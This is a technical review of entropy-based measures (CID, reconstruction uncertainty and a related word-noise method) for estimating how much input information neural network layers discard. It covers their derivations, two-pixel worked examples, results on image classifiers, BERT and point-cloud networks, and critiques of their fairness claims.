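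The individual terms Hᵢ map where in the photograph the layer discards the most information. Ma and colleagues' conference slides give the example of a layer that uses 60% of the information in the foreground pixels and 35% of the information in the background pixels. CID can't produce such percentages, because the terms have no natural zero or maximum.

Ma and colleagues rightly point out that the noise in different pixels can be independent even though the pixels of a photograph are not, but using independent noise restricts what the measure can detect. For example, a layer that acts as a simple edge detector responds only to the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels. Brightening both pixels equally leaves its feature unchanged, so the layer has discarded their shared brightness. Independent noise rarely brightens both by the same amount, and any mismatch changes the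 feature, so both pixels get a small σ and CID misses the loss. Guan and colleagues' word noise has the same limitation.

To find the σ values, Ma and colleagues minimise

Loss(σ) = (1/δ_f²) · E‖f′ − f‖² − λ Σᵢ Hᵢ

where f′ is the feature of the noisy picture. This is Guan and colleagues' loss with a different normaliser. Instead of the variance over a dataset, δ_f² measures how strongly the layer responds to very faint noise in this particular photograph:

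δ_f² = lim E‖h(x′) − f‖² / ξ² as ξ → 0, with noise of standard deviation ξ on every pixel

For a smooth layer, this is the sum of all the pixels' local sensitivities. Like the variance, it does not change when the layer is uniformly rescaled.

The full procedure for one photograph and one layer is as follows.

1. Run the photograph x through the network and record the layer's feature f.
2. Estimate δ_f² by adding the same very faint noise to every pixel, averaging the squared change in the feature and dividing by ξ².
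3. Give every pixel a starting value of σᵢ.
4. Draw a random number from a standard Gaussian for each pixel, multiply it by σᵢ and add the result to the pixel. Run the noisy picture through the network to get f′.
5. Compute the loss and adjust the σ values by gradient descent. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with fresh noise until the σ values settle.
7. Compare the average squared change in the feature with its target, β × δ_f². If the change is too large, lower λ and continue; if it is too small, raise λ.
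8. Convert each σᵢ into Hᵢ, and add up the results if a single number is needed.

The optimisation stops when it reaches the target in step 7, β, which Ma and colleagues set to 0.00015 for every layer and every network. If every pixel received the same noise, a standard deviation of √0.00015, or about 0.012, would reach this target. For pixel values from 0 to 1, that is about three brightness levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The optimisation redistributes this noise, giving less to pixels that affect the feature strongly and more to those that don't.

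For example, the two-pixel layer from the first section, h(x) = (3x₁, 4x₁ + x₂), has local sensitivities of 25 and 1. This gives δ_f² = 26, so the feature's average squared change may be 26 × 0.00015 = 0.0039. Noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ produces an average squared change of 25σ₁² + σ₂². The entropy is highest when each pixel uses half the allowance, which gives σ₁ ≈ 0.0088 and σ₂ ≈ 0.0442. The entropies are then about −4.8 and −2.5 bits. By this measure, the layer discards 2.3 bits more of x₂ than of x₁, because the noise on x₂ can have five times the standard deviation.

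The fixed allowance is Ma and colleagues' main change to the earlier method. Guan and colleagues normalise the feature change but set no explicit target for it, and Ma and colleagues object that different layers may then have different ranges of features. The fixed allowance also simplifies the calculation, because controlling the average change requires choosing only β. The original condition, that the feature stays within a range with high probability, would require choosing both the range and the probability.

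Ma and colleagues' 2019 version defined the normaliser as the squared change caused by one small, fixed amount of noise. It used a noise setting of 0.01 and allowed 1.5 times the resulting change. If 0.01 was the standard deviation, the allowance is 1.5 × 0.01² = 0.00015, which equals the later β. In the printed formula, however, 0.01 is the variance, which would make the allowance a hundred times larger. The 2022 version removes this ambiguity by dividing by ξ² and taking the limit.

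### Concentration

A high CID can be desirable, since a feature that ignores irrelevant detail is also less sensitive to noise. But the total doesn't show whether a layer discards the sky or the bird. In the extreme case, a layer that outputs zero for every picture is unaffected by noise but useless.

Ma and colleagues therefore define concentration as the average Hᵢ over the background minus the average Hᵢ over the object. A person must first mark the object by tracing its outline or drawing a box around it. If the average is −3 bits for the background and −5 bits for the bird, the concentration is 2 bits, which means that background pixels typically tolerate four times as much noise as the bird's pixels. Changing the brightness scale shifts both averages equally, so it doesn't affect the concentration.

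The box and the crop both affect what counts as background. A box around a bird with spread wings contains a lot of sky, which then counts as bird. For the measurements of concentration by layer, Ma and colleagues also cropped each photograph to 1.5 times the width and height of the box, so the box fills 44% of the crop and "background" means the bird's immediate surroundings. They add that the measure is unsuitable for tasks in which the background matters. A classifier that uses the sea to recognise a gull would score lower for doing so, even if this makes it more accurate.

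They also try to connect concentration with the information bottleneck, a theory according to which a good feature keeps information about the label while discarding the rest of the input. They define efficiency as ρ = I(F;Y)/I(X;F), the information that the feature F holds about the label Y divided by the information it holds about the input X. They then derive

ρ = C₁ + (C₂ × concentration − C₃) / (2(C₄ − CID))

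where C₁ to C₄ are constants, C₂ is positive and C₄ is larger than CID. Between two networks with the same CID, the one with higher concentration would be more efficient.

The derivation depends on several strong assumptions. It uses CID in place of H(X|F), although CID describes the neighbourhood of individual photographs. It treats the object and the background as independent once the feature is known. It also assumes that a fixed share of the uncertainty in each region concerns the label, that this share is much larger for the object, and that neither share differs between networks.

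The derivation also defines "concentration" differently from the measure. It subtracts the total entropy of the object from that of the background, whereas the measure subtracts the average entropy per pixel. The two results are proportional only if the regions are equally large, so the formula makes the link plausible but doesn't prove it for the quantity that Ma and colleagues measure.

### Reconstruction uncertainty

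CID measures how strongly a pixel influences a feature, while reconstruction uncertainty (RU) addresses whether the pixel's value can be recovered from the feature. Ma and colleagues discuss invertible networks, where the input can be computed exactly from any layer. Such a network can still shrink the activations that unimportant pixels cause. More noise can then be added to those pixels without changing the feature much, so CID counts them as largely discarded. Ma and colleagues accept this result because they define discarding by numerical influence.

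RU requires a decoder, a second network that receives a layer's feature and tries to rebuild the photograph. Ma and colleagues train it to minimise the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt picture. They then add noise to the input as before, pass the changed feature f′ to the decoder and record how far each rebuilt pixel x̂′ᵢ lies from its true value xᵢ:

Ĥᵢ = ½ log E(xᵢ − x̂′ᵢ)² + ½ log(2πe)

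The search for σ follows the same steps as for CID, with the same normaliser and β, but it maximises the entropy of the rebuilt picture instead of the entropy of the noise.

RU is measured from the true value because a decoder can be consistently wrong. A decoder that has learned nothing and always returns a uniform grey picture would seem perfectly certain if we measured only how much the rebuilt pixels vary. A white pixel rebuilt as mid-grey is off by 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, which gives an RU of about 1 bit, while a pixel with a typical error of 0.01 gets about −4.6 bits. RU therefore combines the decoder's ordinary error with the variation that the noise causes. With a β this small, the ordinary error may well make up most of RU, which would then be close to the logarithm of a reconstruction error and only loosely an entropy.

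Ma and colleagues give two cases in which CID and RU disagree. In the first, a photograph shows a white wall and the network gives one of the wall's pixels a weight of zero. No amount of noise on that pixel can change the feature, so its CID is infinite. But the decoder can still rebuild it from the neighbouring pixels, which have the same colour, so its RU is low. (In practice the optimisation stops after a limited number of steps, so the reported CID of such a pixel is finite and depends on when it stops.)

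In the other case, the feature is the sum of all the pixels, f = Σxᵢ. Noise on any pixel changes the sum, so every pixel has a limited CID and the layer uses all of them. But many different pictures have the same sum, so the decoder can't recover which pixels were bright and which were dark. RU is therefore high for a photograph with any contrast. For the bird photograph, a layer may ignore most of the individual sky pixels while its feature still allows a decoder to reconstruct the blue sky realistically. The sky would then count as discarded under CID but as still available under RU.

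The result depends on the decoder, because a better one recovers more from the same feature. Ma and colleagues therefore use one basic design for all comparisons, with six residual blocks (groups of layers with a skip connection). Features from deep layers have a lower resolution than the photograph, so the decoder's first two to four blocks also include enlarging layers, depending on the size of the feature. This means the decoders are not identical across layers. With eight blocks instead of six, the RU maps looked much the same.

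### What the measures cost

Ma and colleagues say a CID or RU map takes about 100 runs of the network, compared with 300 for Integrated Gradients and 5,000 for LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs for many altered copies of one input. These numbers depend on the settings they chose, and users of all three methods can trade accuracy for speed. The 100 runs match the 100 rounds of updates they report, which suggests each round uses a single noisy picture.

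The comparison somewhat understates the computation CID and RU need, because 100 runs produce a map for only one layer, while Integrated Gradients and LIME explain the network's output once. Covering the eight layers of AlexNet and the sixteen of VGG-16 takes 2,400 runs per photograph, although the runs for early layers can stop before the end of the network. The count also excludes training a decoder for each layer, which RU requires. The figure of 100 updates is not standard either. Microsoft's tutorial uses 5,000 for the five-word example, which took only about eight seconds because the "layer" was a single weighted sum.

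## What did these measures find when applied to real networks?

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers applied CID, RU, and Guan and colleagues' measure to language models, image classifiers, and networks that process 3D shapes. Later layers usually discarded more of the input than earlier ones, and most networks discarded more of the background than of the object. The evidence that these scores also track accuracy and robustness is weaker.

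The networks are small by 2026 standards. VGG-19 has about 144 million parameters and the 12-layer version of BERT has about 110 million, while today's large language models have hundreds of billions or more. The studies also come from a connected group of researchers. Quanshi Zhang is the corresponding author of both original papers and three of the four later ones, and the fourth shares an author with Guan and colleagues' paper.

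### Tests with a known answer

We can check a measure only when we know in advance what it should show, which is true of few of these experiments. The sequence-reversal task is one of them. Guan and colleagues generated random strings of the letters a, b, c and d and trained a two-layer LSTM with an attention mechanism to output each string backwards, which it did with 81.21% accuracy. To choose the next letter, such a network can find the letters it has just produced in the original string and output the one before them. The fitted noise matched this procedure. In one example, the network had just output c and then b, and the correct next letter was a. Its last hidden layer kept those two output letters, along with a, b and c from the original string. The match is persuasive, but it was judged by eye from example maps.

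Ma and colleagues ran the clearest test of CID by deliberately damaging networks. They replaced one of the last two convolutional layers of VGG-16 and VGG-19 with a layer of only four filters, which cut its output from 512 channels to four. They trained the damaged and original versions to tell birds from random other images. CID rose sharply at the damaged layer. This shows that CID responds to a severe bottleneck, but not that it can rank two intact layers whose losses differ only slightly.

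A measure of discarded information should also never fall with depth, because of the data processing inequality. No theorem guarantees this for noise-based scores, but they mostly behaved this way, which counts in their favour. In ResNets, a family of image networks with skip connections, CID rose steadily from block to block at every noise allowance Ma and colleagues chose.

Ma and colleagues also trained autoencoders, networks that have to rebuild their input, using ResNets as the encoders. The autoencoders and the classifiers had similar CID curves. This result is harder to explain, because one would expect a classifier, which has to produce only the label, to discard more than an autoencoder, which has to reproduce the whole picture. CID's definition concerns influence, not recoverability, so the result doesn't contradict it. But it suggests that the shape of a CID curve may depend more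 on the architecture than on what the network has learned to keep.

Rescaling is also a test with a known answer, since the score should stay the same. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes the VGG-16 rescaling test with the factors reversed, and also reports that the entropy maps did not change. Its procedure contains the same mistake with the second layer's bias as Ma and colleagues' 2022 version.

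### Maps that find the bird

Ma and colleagues used CID as a heatmap method in two of their experiments. In the first, they trained ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on uncropped bird photographs and measured recall, the share of pixels inside a hand-drawn box around the bird that a method marked as important. For CID, the important pixels are those with low entropy.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
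| CID | 0.493 | 0.578 |
| CAM | 0.367 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM | 0.355 | 0.507 |
| LRP | not tested | 0.489 |

CID scores highest on both networks, but a map's score depends on how well it covers the bird, regardless of what information the layer retains. If a layer retained the branch in full detail, an accurate map would mark the branch too, and could score lower than an inaccurate map that marked only the bird. The result is good evidence that CID makes useful heatmaps but very little evidence that its values are correct. Ma and colleagues note that they did not design CID to locate objects.

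In the second experiment, they removed pixels from bird photographs, starting with the least important, and tracked the accuracy of an AlexNet. Accuracy fell more slowly when CID chose the pixels than when gradients, gradient times input, guided backpropagation or LRP did. This test is closer to what CID is meant to measure, because it shows that the network can do without the pixels that CID counts as discarded. However, it tests the pixels' effect on the output rather than on a layer's feature, and pixel-removal tests have other problems.

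### Four language models

Guan and colleagues compared BERT with a smaller Transformer, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN) on three tasks. The networks had to judge whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing (QQP). The CoLA score is a correlation, so guessing gives about 0.

| Model | SST-2 (accuracy) | CoLA (correlation) | QQP (accuracy) |
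|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.23% | 0.611 | 91.29% |
| Transformer | 82.45% | 0.156 | 76.37% |
| LSTM | 84.86% | 0.130 | 86.58% |
| CNN | 82.00% | 0.099 | 80.99% |

In 100 sampled film reviews, the words that BERT's last layer kept most often included "film", "little" and "comedy", while the other models often kept "and", "the" and "a". In one review that praised a film as a rare bird with more than enough charm to make it memorable, BERT dropped "to" and "it" first and "enough" near the end, but kept "charm" and "memorable". The LSTM focused on the first half of the sentence and lost "memorable", and the Transformer failed to distinguish "to" from "bird". Only the CNN showed no gradual loss, because four of its layers process the sentence in parallel.

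Guan and colleagues attribute BERT's accuracy partly to this early filtering. They suggest that the LSTM and the CNN rely too much on runs of neighbouring words, and that the Transformer may be too flexible to learn well. These explanations are plausible, but the maps can't establish them. Only BERT was pre-trained, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its architecture from that of pre-training. The LSTM also beat the Transformer on two of the three tasks, despite its supposed weakness.

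They also varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, in a three-layer Transformer. With the strongest penalty, the last layer kept only the word "rare"; with half that penalty, it also kept "charm". They conclude that a weaker penalty would help, but a developer could have concluded this from the accuracies alone, because the heavily penalised models were less accurate.

Their study of word attributes adds less than it seems to. For "unhappiness", the concept scores fell with depth in all four models. They interpret this as later layers relying more on the general concept than on the specific word. But if the scores come from the fitted Gaussian, they must fall whenever the noise on the word grows, so the decline is only another measure of the same loss of word information. In that case, the Transformer's failure to single out "negative emotion" would also reflect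 its word vectors, which it learned from a random start.

During training, the LSTM's layers first took in more information about the words and later compressed it, while BERT's layers stayed fairly stable apart from some adjustment in the last few.

### Concentration and accuracy

Ma and colleagues' plots of concentration by layer are the most relevant results for the photograph of the bird on its branch. Compared with AlexNet, the VGG networks concentrated less on the bird in early layers and more in late ones, with an abrupt change in the last few, fully connected layers. By this measure, VGG-16 retains information about the branch and the sky until later layers than AlexNet does, then discards more of it. Deeper networks also usually had higher CID and RU than shallow ones.

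Ma and colleagues plotted concentration against accuracy, with one point for each network, and found that more accurate networks usually had higher concentration. These networks may also differ in depth and size, so the plot doesn't show that higher concentration explains their accuracy. In the damage experiment, cutting a layer down to four filters was supposed to make the network worse, but it slightly raised concentration. Ma and colleagues explain that the damaged network encoded fewer and simpler features, which were more discriminative. That may be right, but it means concentration can rise when a network is damaged as well as when it improves.

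### Does discarding more make a network more robust?

Ma and colleagues pruned a VGG-16 to several sizes by removing weights. Pruning lowered CID and had no clear effect on RU or concentration. They infer that a pruned network is worse at filtering out redundant pixels and therefore more sensitive to noise. (Their maps of individual pixels hardly changed even after they removed 93.3% of the parameters.)

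To test the inference, they attacked each network by making the smallest change that would move a photograph to the boundary with a wrong class. They did this for the 20 most probable wrong classes and averaged the sizes of the changes. A larger average means a more robust network.

| Parameters kept | Change in CID, last layer | Average size of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.00276 |
| 38.0% | −0.003 | 0.00281 |
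| 12.8% | −0.005 | 0.00254 |
| 8.0% | −0.033 | 0.00109 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that higher CID usually indicates higher robustness. But the network pruned to 38% of its parameters has lower CID than the original and is slightly more robust. The next one is only 8% less robust than the original, so the evidence for the trend comes mainly from the most heavily pruned network. Even in that network, if −0.033 is an average per pixel, the tolerated noise shrank by only about 3%, while the attack needed to fool the network shrank by about 60%. Severe pruning may simply have made the classifier worse and left many photographs close to a decision boundary.

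A comparison of two AlexNets supports the claim better. Ma and colleagues trained one of them on attacked images, a standard way to increase robustness. That network discarded more information than the normally trained one and concentrated more on the bird.

Networks for 3D point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space, don't show the same relationship. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2019) measured seven of them in *Verifiability and Predictability*, using a standard collection of 3D shapes and a fully connected layer near the output. RSCNN discarded the most information but was the second least robust to attack. PointConv discarded the second least and was the most robust. Across all seven, the rank correlation between the amount of information discarded and robustness is about −0.36. With so few networks, that is consistent with no relationship, but it fits poorly with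 a general rule that discarding more information makes a network more robust.

With point clouds, some common operations ignore certain points completely, so the fitted noise on those points could grow without limit. Shen and colleagues capped every standard deviation at 0.08, and the totals therefore depend partly on the cap.

They mainly wanted to find out what particular components do. To measure sensitivity to rotation, they compared the noise patterns for the same object in different orientations. Removing a component that encodes orientation from a network called PointSIFT raised this sensitivity from 3.931 to 7.274 on one dataset, as they had predicted, but lowered it from 6.308 to 5.619 on a dataset of 3D digits. Comparing versions of one network avoids most of the difficulties of comparing architectures, but the results may not carry over to other data.

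### Counting what a student network learns

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to imitate the features or outputs of a teacher network. Ma and colleagues found that AlexNets trained this way discarded less information than an ordinary AlexNet. In *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) used the same idea to count "visual concepts". They divided each picture into a 16 × 16 grid, fitted one noise level to each cell, and counted the cells whose entropy was more than 0.2 below the background average. Zhang and colleagues call these cells "knowledge points" in their extended version of the study.

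At the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a student had an average of 43.77 such cells on the bird, while a network of the same design trained from scratch had 22.50. But the student's teacher had first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In another experiment, where the teacher also trained from scratch, the student averaged only 29.57, about two thirds of the way back to 22.50. Much of the apparent benefit of distillation may therefore come from the additional pictures the teacher saw.

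There are also exceptions. With ResNet-152 on the bird dataset, the student had slightly fewer counted cells than the ordinary network at all three layers tested. At one layer of a VGG-16 trained on mammals, the teacher had fewer than its student (38.76 against 42.74). Cheng and colleagues attribute the teacher's lower count to its higher average background entropy, but a higher background average should raise the count, because it makes it easier for a cell to fall 0.2 below that average.

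The counts themselves depend heavily on the settings. Zhang and colleagues repeated the VGG-16 comparison with different thresholds and grids:

| Setting | Student | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.15, 16 × 16 grid | 54.53 | 26.43 |
| Threshold 0.2, 16 × 16 grid | 43.77 | 22.50 |
| Threshold 0.25, 16 × 16 grid | 34.73 | 19.90 |
| Threshold 0.2, 28 × 28 grid | 82.70 | 50.77 |

The student has the higher count every time, so the comparison within one architecture is fairly reliable. Comparisons between architectures are not, because Cheng and colleagues used a different threshold for AlexNet, 0.25, on the grounds that it has fewer layers. An AlexNet count therefore measures something different from a VGG-16 count, even though the paper presents its entropy-based approach as allowing fair comparisons between networks.

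Zhang and colleagues extended the experiments to BERT and point clouds. They also found that distillation reduced the number of knowledge points on both the object and the background when students imitated only a ten-number output. They attribute this to a separate effect of distillation, the selection of easy training examples, and restrict their main claim to students that imitate a teacher's hidden layers.

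### Debugging tools and larger models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, built a modified version of Guan and colleagues' measure into DeepNLPVis, an interactive tool for debugging text classifiers. The original adds noise to the input words and measures the effect on a hidden layer, while DeepNLPVis adds noise to a word's hidden state and measures the effect on the prediction. The modified version therefore shows a word's importance to the output, and no longer shows how much of the input a layer holds. The direction in which the prediction moves also shows which class the word supports.

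In a case study on film reviews, an expert used the tool to find that BERT treated "dvd" as a negative word, because it appeared in 39 negative training examples and 14 positive ones. The expert removed "dvd" and one other word from the training data and corrected two inconsistent labels. After retraining, the model correctly classified eight reviews it had previously got wrong. The expert then noticed that words such as "love" and "bad" had surprisingly little influence in the last layers and added a small trainable module there. Accuracy rose from 93.23% to 93.92%, which corresponds to a rise from 813 to 819 correct answers on the 872 reviews in the validation set. Li and colleagues show that the tool can lead an expert to real faults in the data, but they don't compare its suggestions with those of another measure, and adding such a module might have helped anyway.

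They expected models the size of GPT-3 to overload the tool's display. BERT still appears to be the largest language model anyone has studied with CID or Guan and colleagues' measure. Recent work on larger language models uses other kinds of entropy. *Layer by Layer* (2025) studies the Pythia and Qwen models using "prompt entropy", which reflects how varied a prompt's token vectors are at a given layer. This entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers when a prompt contained more repeated tokens.

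*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of hidden states in Llama 3.2-1B from 262,144 text samples. At a given position in the text, deeper layers had higher entropy. Guan and colleagues found a gradual loss, but they joined the hidden states from all positions before measuring each layer. The joined states can't gain information about the input, whereas the state at a single position can, because attention brings in information from earlier words.

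## Are the entropy-based measures themselves fair?

Ma and colleagues write that the lack of a fixed range for the feature in Guan and colleagues' measure "significantly hurts the fairness" of comparisons between layers, whereas their own measure fixes the range at β times δ_f². They also defend CID and RU more generally, on the grounds that both are entropies and entropy is a generic quantity in information theory. But CID is the entropy of artificial noise, and the amount of noise depends on how much change in the feature the researcher allows. CID scores are therefore comparable only if the allowed changes are comparable.

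### Solving the linear case

Neither paper works out what its loss gives for a simple layer, so the short solution below is not theirs. For a linear layer h(x) = Wx + b with n inputs, the local sensitivity aᵢ of input i is the squared length of column i of W. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σᵢ to each input i changes the feature by an average squared distance of Σ aᵢσᵢ².

Setting the derivative of the CID loss to zero gives aᵢσᵢ² = λδ_f²/2. The right-hand side is the same for every input, so each input uses an equal share of the allowed change. The whole allowance is βδ_f², and δ_f² is the sum of the sensitivities, or n times their average A. Each input's share is therefore βA, which gives

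σᵢ² = βA / aᵢ

Adding up the entropies gives the layer's total:

CID = (n/2) log(2πeβ) + (n/2) log(A/G)

G is the geometric mean of the sensitivities (the nth root of their product). The first term is the same for every layer, so CID differs between layers only through the ratio A/G. This ratio is 1 when all the sensitivities are equal and grows as they become more uneven. So for a linear layer, CID measures how unevenly the layer responds to its inputs.

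Guan and colleagues' loss gives a similar result. If aᵢ now stands for the combined sensitivity of the K numbers that represent word i, the solution is

σᵢ² = Kλσ_S² / (2aᵢ)

For a sentence of n words, the noise changes the hidden state by nKλσ_S²/2 in total. If λ is fixed, this is the same share of the variance σ_S² at every layer. The method therefore keeps the feature within a range, although the range is never stated explicitly. Ma and colleagues' objection would still apply if λ differed between layers, and Guan and colleagues call λ a hyperparameter without giving its value. The objection also partly applies when the noise is too large for the layer to act linearly, because the two terms of the loss then balance at a different share of the variance.

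The two methods thus differ mainly in their yardstick. One allows a change in proportion to how much the feature varies across the dataset, the other in proportion to how strongly it responds to faint noise. (Ma and colleagues call δ_f² the "inherent variance" of the feature, but it is a sum of sensitivities.) The choice affects only the overall level of a layer's scores. Both formulas contain the same 1/aᵢ, so within one layer the two maps differ by a constant. Concentration doesn't depend on the yardstick at all:

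concentration = ½ × (average of log aᵢ on the object − average of log aᵢ on the background)

These sensitivities are squared gradients. A trained network is not linear, but any smooth layer is almost linear for small enough noise, and Ma and colleagues also rely on this "local linearity". To that extent, CID is a function of the same hidden-layer gradients that they reject as unfair, combined so that the overall scale cancels.

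The approximation is worst for inputs that a layer nearly ignores. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, an input of average sensitivity gets noise with a standard deviation of about 0.012. An input with a ten-thousandth of the average sensitivity would get 1.2, which is more than the whole brightness range. Fitting the noise can reveal something for such inputs that a gradient can't, but the result depends on how far the fitting gets. Ma and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for 100 rounds. If they used Adam, an optimiser whose steps are about the size of the learning rate, and made one step per round, each σ could move only about 0.01 from its starting value.

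The formula also shows that, in the linear case, changing β adds the same amount to every layer's total, so it can't change the order of the layers. Ma and colleagues found that CID rose with depth in the ResNets at every value of β and took this as evidence that the choice of β didn't matter, but the result mostly confirms that the noise was small.

### Layers with two pixels

Four tiny layers show where the formulas work and where they fail. Each takes two pixels with equal variance across the dataset as input. The scores are in bits, relative to a layer that copies both pixels, and σ_S² is the variance summed over the layer's units.

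| Layer | What it loses | CID | Guan and colleagues, unrelated pixels | Guan and colleagues, pixels with correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | The difference | 0 | 0 | +0.93 |
| x₁ − x₂ | The shared brightness | 0 | 0 | −3.32 |
| (3x₁, x₂) | Nothing | +0.74 | +0.74 | +0.74 |

The layer x₁ + x₂ can't distinguish a white pixel next to a black one from a black pixel next to a white one, but it has the same CID as the perfect copy because it responds equally to both pixels. Likewise, a layer that reduced all 150,528 numbers of a colour photograph to their sum would have the same CID as one that copied the photograph. This is the lowest CID that any linear layer can have, since A/G is never below 1.

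The layer (3x₁, x₂) has the opposite problem. Dividing its first unit by 3 recovers both pixels exactly, yet its CID is 0.74 bits (0.51 nats) higher than the copy's.

Both errors can occur in one network. In one example, the first layer computes (3x₁, x₂), and the second adds a third of the first unit to the second unit, which gives x₁ + x₂. The second layer loses information, but CID falls by 0.74 bits, so CID can violate the data processing inequality. Ma and colleagues found that CID rises steadily in ResNets, but its definition doesn't guarantee this in other networks.

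When the pixels are unrelated, the two yardsticks are proportional and the two measures agree. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, and the variance can then be misleading. With a correlation of 0.9, a layer that computes x₁ − x₂ loses 95% of the pixels' variation. The remaining variation is so small that the method allows hardly any noise, and the layer scores 3.3 bits below a perfect copy, which wrongly implies that it kept more information than the copy.

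Normalising by the variance works better in another case. Suppose a layer takes one pixel as input and outputs nearly 0 if it is dark and nearly 1 if it is light, with a smooth but steep step between them. The layer discards almost all the differences between light shades. With a single input, A and G are always equal, so CID is about −4.3 bits for this layer, for a copying layer and for any other smooth layer that responds to the pixel at all. Guan and colleagues' measure allows much more noise in a light pixel, because the output varies a lot across the dataset but barely changes when that pixel changes slightly. Ma and colleagues' normalisation removes this kind of loss, in which a layer becomes less responsive to everything at once. Neither normalisation is better in general.

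### Invertible networks and halved filters

The layer (3x₁, x₂) is a small invertible network. Ma and colleagues themselves call such networks a typical failure case, because CID's assumption about the range of features makes it sensitive to the size of each unit's activations. In the two-pixel example, replacing the factor 3 with 100 raises the excess CID from 0.74 to 5.6 bits. Larger factors raise it without limit, so an invertible layer, which loses no information, can score higher than layers that lose some.

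Their second example is an ordinary trained network with the weights of half its filters halved. They agree that this discards no information in theory. They report no measurement of the effect, but the linear formula gives a rough estimate. If all sensitivities were equal beforehand, and the halved filters respond to one half of the inputs and the untouched filters to the other, average CID rises by 0.16 bits per input number. With natural logarithms the rise is 0.11, more than three times the largest change they report from pruning, if those figures are also averages per pixel. If every filter instead responds to the whole picture in similar proportions, all the sensitivities shrink together and CID hardly changes.

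Rescaling some filters relative to others can also change concentration. Suppose some filters respond only to the bird, and the rest only to the branch and the sky. Halving the outputs of the bird filters makes the layer tolerate twice as much noise on the bird relative to the background, which lowers concentration by exactly 1 bit.

In reply, the authors appeal to their definition of discarding as a loss of numerical influence, and add that there is no strict way to quantify how much information a layer discards. The definition is consistent, and it is useful in practice when something disturbs the features. For example, rounding activations to low precision destroys the smallest differences first, so a pixel whose effect a layer has shrunk a hundredfold is at real risk of being lost.

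However, the reply undermines the claim to fairness. Numerical size depends on how a network is parameterised, which is Ma and colleagues' objection to gradients. In a ReLU network, doubling the next layer's weights on the halved filters makes every pixel affect the output exactly as before, but CID at the halved layer still changes. Their VGG-16 test couldn't detect this because it divided a whole layer by one number, and δ_f² cancels a uniform change by construction. Ma and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that the metrics "ensure the fairness of comparisons between different layers of different DNNs".

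The numerical reading also conflicts with the formula linking concentration to efficiency, which uses CID in place of H(X|F). H(X|F) depends on how well X can be recovered from F, so in an invertible network it is as low as possible, however high CID is.

### Distance, noise and picture size

Both methods use the ordinary squared distance between features, which gives changes in all units equal weight. Guan and colleagues justify this with a bell curve that has the same variance in every unit. If units differ in scale, those with the largest scale dominate the distance.

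One could divide each unit by its own standard deviation first. Halving a filter would then make no difference, and (3x₁, x₂) would score the same as the copy. But a unit that hardly varies would count as much as any other, and the result would depend on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary in transformers that use RMSNorm. This scaling would also leave x₁ + x₂ tied with the copy under CID.

That tie occurs because the noise is independent. If the noise could be correlated, it could brighten one pixel and darken the other by the same amount. The sum would stay the same however large the change, so CID would be infinite, as it should be for a layer that ignores one direction completely. But any linear layer with fewer units than inputs ignores some directions, so the 4,096-unit layers of both AlexNet and VGG-16 would probably score close to infinity, and CID could no longer rank them.

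Ma and colleagues assume independent noise to make the computation easier. This is reasonable, since a full covariance matrix for a 224 × 224 colour picture has about 22.7 billion entries. But the assumption also keeps the scores of narrow layers finite by hiding the losses that involve combinations of pixels.

Ma and colleagues' condition that networks must share an input size also follows from the formula. With β = 0.00015, each input number contributes about −4.3 bits to the total before accounting for differences in sensitivity. A layer that copies its input discards nothing, but its CID is about −648,000 bits for a 224 × 224 colour picture and about −2.6 million bits for a 448 × 448 one.

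Equal size is not quite enough for a fair comparison, because β is measured in squared brightness. Many image networks first divide pixel values by their standard deviation, roughly 0.23 on a scale of 0 to 1. The same β then represents noise with about a quarter of the amplitude it would have in a network that reads the original values. Comparing the two networks fairly would require converting β and the resulting entropies to a common scale.

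Layer width can also affect Guan and colleagues' score. They don't specify whether the variance σ_S² is a total over the units or an average. If it is an average, adding an exact duplicate of every unit doubles the sensitivities but leaves the variance unchanged. The score then falls by half a bit per input number, as if the wider layer had retained more information. CID doesn't have this problem, because δ_f² doubles along with the sensitivities.

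### Does a shared decoder make RU fair?

RU detects the loss that CID misses in x₁ + x₂. Suppose the two pixels have brightness 0.9 and 0.1. If they follow the same distribution across the dataset, a decoder that receives only their sum can do no better on average than to split it equally. It returns 0.5 for both and is off by 0.4 on each, which gives an RU of about 0.7 bits per pixel. For the copying layer, a perfect decoder gives an RU of −4.3 bits.

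The objection about invertible networks also applies to RU. Ma and colleagues point out that the decoder for such a network could, in theory, be the network run backwards. It would then rebuild the noisy picture exactly, so its error would be the added noise. RU would equal CID for every pixel, and (3x₁, x₂) would again score 0.74 bits more than the copy. A trained decoder's errors may hide this effect, but then RU mostly measures how well the decoder works.

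Ma and colleagues argue that sharing one decoder design keeps RU values comparable, but they also admit that networks with different architectures usually need different decoders. If so, a shared design favours whichever network it suits.

Their evidence that this doesn't matter is the similarity between the maps from six-block and eight-block decoders. That rules out a strong dependence on depth within one family of decoders, but it doesn't test whether the family suits some layers better than others. VGG-16's last convolutional layer still arranges its activations in a grid that matches the picture, while the 4,096 units of the next layer have no spatial arrangement. A convolutional decoder has to learn how to map those units to positions in the picture. If RU jumps between these two layers, the cause could be lost information or the extra mapping the decoder has to learn. Repeating the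 measurement with a different kind of decoder, and checking whether the layers keep the same order by RU, would help to separate the two.

### Does the information that matters lie on the bird?

In the linear analysis, concentration is a fairer measure than total CID because the allowance, the brightness scale and any uniform rescaling all cancel. Apart from the filter problem, its remaining weakness is that it assumes the information relevant to the task lies in the foreground.

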